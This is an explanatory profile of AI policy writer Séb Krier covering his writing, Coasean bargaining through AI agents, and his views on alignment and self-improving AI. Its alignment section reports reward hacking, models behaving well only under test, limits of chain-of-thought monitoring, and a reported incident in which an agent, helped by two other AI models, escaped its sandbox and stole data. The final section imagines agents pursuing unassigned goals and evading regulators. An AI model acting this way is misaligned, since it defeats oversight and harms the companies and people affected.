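Krier was writing about AI policy online before he had much of an audience. His Substack newsletter, Technologik, dates from about 2020, when he posted a piece on how governments could keep the AI field growing and competitive. He described the newsletter as a place for "long things" and seldom used it. Reletter's *Technologik*, an out-of-date directory entry, lists only one other post, from about 2023, which is a guide to AI newsletters. The entry also includes his description of himself as "in house jester at DeepMind".

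He posts far more on X. Some of his posts explain research, such as a February 2024 thread on Concordia, DeepMind's software for simulating groups of people with language models. Others make fun of the AI debate. In one that Benzell retold on the podcast, a caveman on a panel says fire is bad, a second says it is good, and a third gets wild applause for saying we need to balance its upsides and downsides. Krier said he was tired of conferences like that and would rather go to private events where people who strongly disagree can argue politely.

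By November 2024 he was well enough known for Faggella to interview him on The Trajectory. His X account had 23,400 followers in June 2026, according to one aggregator site.

In December 2025, Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, ran the post "Séb Krier, continued", which linked to an earlier one about him. Krier, a longtime reader of the blog, wrote to Cowen to say how pleased he was, though his friends were less impressed. When Fradkin asked whether he had set out to get Cowen's attention, Krier said he had not.

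A long post from November 2025, which the blog New Savanna reposted in *AGI considered as a collection of complex "things"* (2025), is typical of his more serious arguments. Krier expects AGI to be a collection of systems and products, shaped by what customers want and can afford, and he objects to picturing AI as a "Sand God" or a new species. Borrowing from Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, he compares it to a stock market or the DMV, the American office that issues driving licences. Both handle information on a scale no person could by reducing people to standard inputs. He therefore argues that safety researchers should focus more on incentives and less on human-like intent. He also thinks governments should look at particular markets and products, and abandon the idea of a single agency like the FDA, which approves medicines in the United States.

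This works better for products than for the models they run on. A few companies build the most capable models, and many products use each one, so the same fault can appear in hospitals, banks and schools at once. A bank regulator would see the fault only in banks. Krier agrees that models still need testing, but he does not say who should be in charge of it.

He told Benzell and Fradkin that he spent at most an hour a day on X, then raised the estimate to an hour and a half, and then to perhaps two. He called his public writing "very separate" from his daily work and said DeepMind seemed fine with it so far. The podcast and the Cosmos Institute state that he speaks or writes in a personal capacity, so his opinions don't represent Google's. He still has a stake in what he writes about, because he works in the industry, and Google might well prefer not to have a single AI regulator.

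### Coasean bargaining

*Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, published on the Cosmos Institute's blog in 2025, is about externalities, the effects of one person's actions on other people, such as smoke from a factory. Governments usually deal with harmful ones through rules and taxes. Krier thinks these tools are often clumsy, because officials cannot know how much each person minds the smoke or what it would cost each factory to stop.

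Ronald Coase suggested in 1960 that the people involved could sometimes settle the matter themselves. If bargaining cost nothing, they would agree on whatever arrangement was worth most to them overall, and the result would be "independent of the legal position". The law would affect only who paid whom. According to Schlag (2023), the economist George Stigler first formulated this as the "Coase theorem" in a 1966 textbook. Coase knew that real bargaining is expensive, because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and make sure the others keep their word. These transaction costs often exceed what anyone would gain from the deal.

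Krier's example on the podcast was a noisy neighbour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a late party is worth £100 to Max and the sleep his neighbour Lena would lose to the noise is worth £60 to her, a difference of £40.

| Cost of making a deal | Max has a right to make noise | Lena has a right to quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Lena would pay up to £60 to stop the party, but Max wants at least £100. The party goes ahead. Max gains £100 and Lena loses £60. | Max pays Lena, say, £80. The party goes ahead. Each of them gains £20. |
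| £50 | The party goes ahead as before. | A deal would cost more than the £40 it is worth, so there is no party. |
| £1 | The party goes ahead as before. | Max pays Lena. The party goes ahead, and they share a gain of £39. |

When making a deal costs nothing, the party happens under either rule, and the rule determines only who ends up better off. When a deal costs £50 to make, the rule also determines whether the party happens. Krier hopes AI agents could cut that cost to about £1. Lena's agent would act on her preferences, such as tolerating loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays, and settle a price with Max's agent almost instantly. Software could hold Max's payment until the party ended on time.

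He told Benzell and Fradkin that such easy negotiation was "a big assumption". He also suggested a way to use existing rules. A council could keep its 11 pm curfew but treat it as the time when the right to decide about noise passes from Max to Lena. Before 11, Lena would have to pay Max to be quiet, and after 11, Max would have to pay Lena for permission to make noise.

The essay applies the same idea to traffic. If your child has asthma, your agent could charge diesel lorries more to use your street, and each lorry's agent would decide whether to pay or go round. A neighbour in labour on her way to hospital would pay nothing.

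### Holdouts

Max had only one neighbour to deal with, but in Krier's scheme a developer who wants to put up an ugly building needs every homeowner nearby to agree, so any of them can demand an absurd price. Krier suggests that the homeowners form a bargaining club. Each member privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer accepts, all the members are paid at a common price. Krier says that nobody gains by exaggerating, because a higher number only adds to the risk that the developer will refuse.

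That is true of most members, but not necessarily of the one with the highest minimum. Suppose four owners would accept £20,000 each and a fifth would accept £50,000. A common price that satisfies everyone must be at least £50,000 each, or £250,000 in total. If the fifth owner suspects that the developer would go up to £300,000, they can enter £60,000 and collect an extra £10,000. Faster software does not remove the temptation to overstate a minimum. In 1983, the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that when a buyer and a seller each keep their true valuation private, no set of bargaining rules can, in general, secure every worthwhile deal without outside money.

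Krier proposes two more safeguards. People who keep naming very high prices would lose voting weight or pay a tax on the price they name, so an owner who claims that a house is worth $10 million would pay tax on $10 million. A group that blocks a project would have to compensate those who lose out, such as tenants who would have had cheaper rents. Both measures would discourage bluffing, but they would also weaken the homeowners' original right, because someone who sincerely hates the building would have to pay to keep it away.

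### Inequality and political power

Rich people may be able to afford better agents. Krier replies that a billionaire's phone is no better than yours, and he expects the advantage of a better model to shrink over time. Governments or charities could also give poorer people vouchers for agents, much as the state provides public defenders. But the phone is a poor comparison because it works just as well whatever phone the other person has, while a slightly better agent could take most of the gain in a negotiation. In the Anthropic trial that Krier mentioned on the podcast, people with weaker models did worse without noticing.

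Krier suggests that agents could help poor people more by making it easier for them to act together. He imagines a factory that wants to increase its emissions near 10,000 residents. Organising that many people is usually too much trouble now, but their agents could form a coalition immediately and name a joint price.

However, vouchers would not make up for a lack of money. Suppose Lena has a newborn baby and would not give up a quiet night for less than £150, but has only £30 to spare. If she has the right to quiet, Max cannot buy it from her, and there is no party. If Max has the right to make noise, she cannot buy him off, and the party goes ahead. Even with free bargaining, the outcome now depends on which rule applies.

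Krier accepts this point. He would start from people's existing legal rights and leave any changes to democratic politics. On some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, he would give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth. He admits that current political systems are slow and often captured by special interests, and hopes agents would improve them too.

Krier also addresses a harder objection, which he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, that people with political power can always go back on a deal because no court stands above the state to enforce its promises. He answers that public prices would make theft more visible and automated audits would make corruption riskier. But a government strong enough to seize property could also switch off the audits, so his answer works best in countries that already have working courts and elections.

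Krier would keep the state to enforce agreements made by agents, for example by making a lorry company pay what its agent promised, and to ban acts such as starting a pandemic, whatever anyone offered to pay. Agents would have to obey the law first, then their provider's terms, and within those limits their user. He compares this arrangement to a set of Russian dolls.

### Friction, agents and legitimacy

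A reader commenting under the essay argued that some transaction costs are useful, giving the example of job applications. When tailoring a CV to a job took an evening, a tailored CV showed that the applicant was interested. With AI, tailoring takes almost no effort, so employers learn less from it. The reader thought that AI interviewers might make up for this, but saw no guarantee that the result would be an improvement.

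Another critic thought that Krier relied too much on personal agents and seemed to be waiting for AGI, when simpler tools could already help people coordinate. The first complaint is fair, because an app that asked everyone in Lena's building which nights they minded noise might do most of what her agent would do. The second is less fair given his later comments. In 2026, he expected agents to be rearranging people's meetings intelligently within a couple of years. He thought deals over noise would take longer, because councils would have to adopt the system and some people would have reasons to resist it.

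Benzell worried that people would not accept decisions made this way. He brought up Helldivers 2, a video game set in a supposed democracy where citizens fill in questionnaires and an algorithm works out the best policies. Krier agreed that this would be very undesirable. He wanted people to choose which matters to handle themselves, and he did not want payments to replace ordinary neighbourliness. But he said he never goes to council meetings, so an agent that told him about a new road on his route would give him more of a say than he has now.

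### Alignment

Krier finds alignment easier than he expected in 2017. He thinks people's fears then came largely from systems that learned simple games by pursuing a single goal. Developers do not train language models that way. He still sees problems, including reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing what its developers wanted. He worries more about people misusing AI than about AI turning against them, and he thinks the harder question is whose values a system should follow.

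Krier also thinks a system could be far more capable than any human and still do what it is told. He has debated such questions with Emmett Shear, the co-founder of Twitch, who wants developers to build AI that cares about people and thinks control alone is the wrong aim.

Krier admitted to Benzell and Fradkin that his view is hard to prove, because someone can always reply that the AI is hiding its real aims. He called this "a bit of this kind of gotcha thing". The objection has some force, because good behaviour is weak evidence if a model can detect when people are testing it. A lot therefore depends on how well people can oversee it outside tests.

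Krier mentioned chain-of-thought monitoring as a sign of progress. This means checking the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and it helps only if that is the reasoning the model actually uses. Companies can also be slow to notice what an agent has done. Der Spiegel (2026) described an incident at OpenAI in which an AI agent got onto the internet, broke into another AI company's system and stole data. Nobody discovered it for several days. Two other AI models had helped the agent out of its restricted environment, so this does not look like a simple case of human misuse.

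### Self-improving AI

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. In *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a 2026 essay on Technologik, Krier accepts that AI already speeds up this work by filtering data, writing code and setting up experiments. He expects models to keep improving faster, but doubts this will transform the whole economy overnight, or even within this decade.

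Money is one limit, because training takes enormous amounts of computing power that customers eventually have to pay for. Krier quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that a company buying a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year could go bankrupt if growth came one year late.

Another limit is the work that still needs people. Krier points out that when 95% of a process is automated, the remaining 5% can delay the whole process. The process can still become much faster, though. If AI eliminates 95 weeks of work from a 100-week project, the project takes five weeks, which is 20 times faster.

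The results then have to be put into practice. Krier imagines someone telling an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The system orders a data centre from a second agent, which orders copper and steel from a third, which orders a fusion reactor from a fourth. Almost all of this trade is between machines, so human buyers do not slow it down. But the agents still have to build the reactor, and the cure still has to work in people and satisfy regulators.

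Other writers put more weight on what will happen inside the labs. In February 2026, FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that automation would raise each leading lab's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands, beginning within a year or two. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, saw at least a 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028, as quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI has also published an account of how coding agents are changing its researchers' daily work.

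Krier could accept much of this and still expect the wider economy to change more slowly. He disagrees more directly about new ideas. He doubts that current systems are original, so he expects the next breakthroughs to come from researchers working with agents. A reader of the essay replied that heavy use of language models may weaken the researchers' ability to come up with new ideas.

His argument also depends on his view of alignment. He writes that there are "no runaway scenarios" as long as AI systems follow instructions. If they stopped, the agents in his Alzheimer's example might go on building data centres for purposes nobody gave them and try to get round the regulators he expects to slow them down.

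Krier told Benzell and Fradkin that he would think things were moving faster than he expected if AI produced major inventions by 2030 in many fields besides mathematics and coding, and businesses adopted them extremely quickly. Another sign would be the leading labs needing far fewer people to train much better models.
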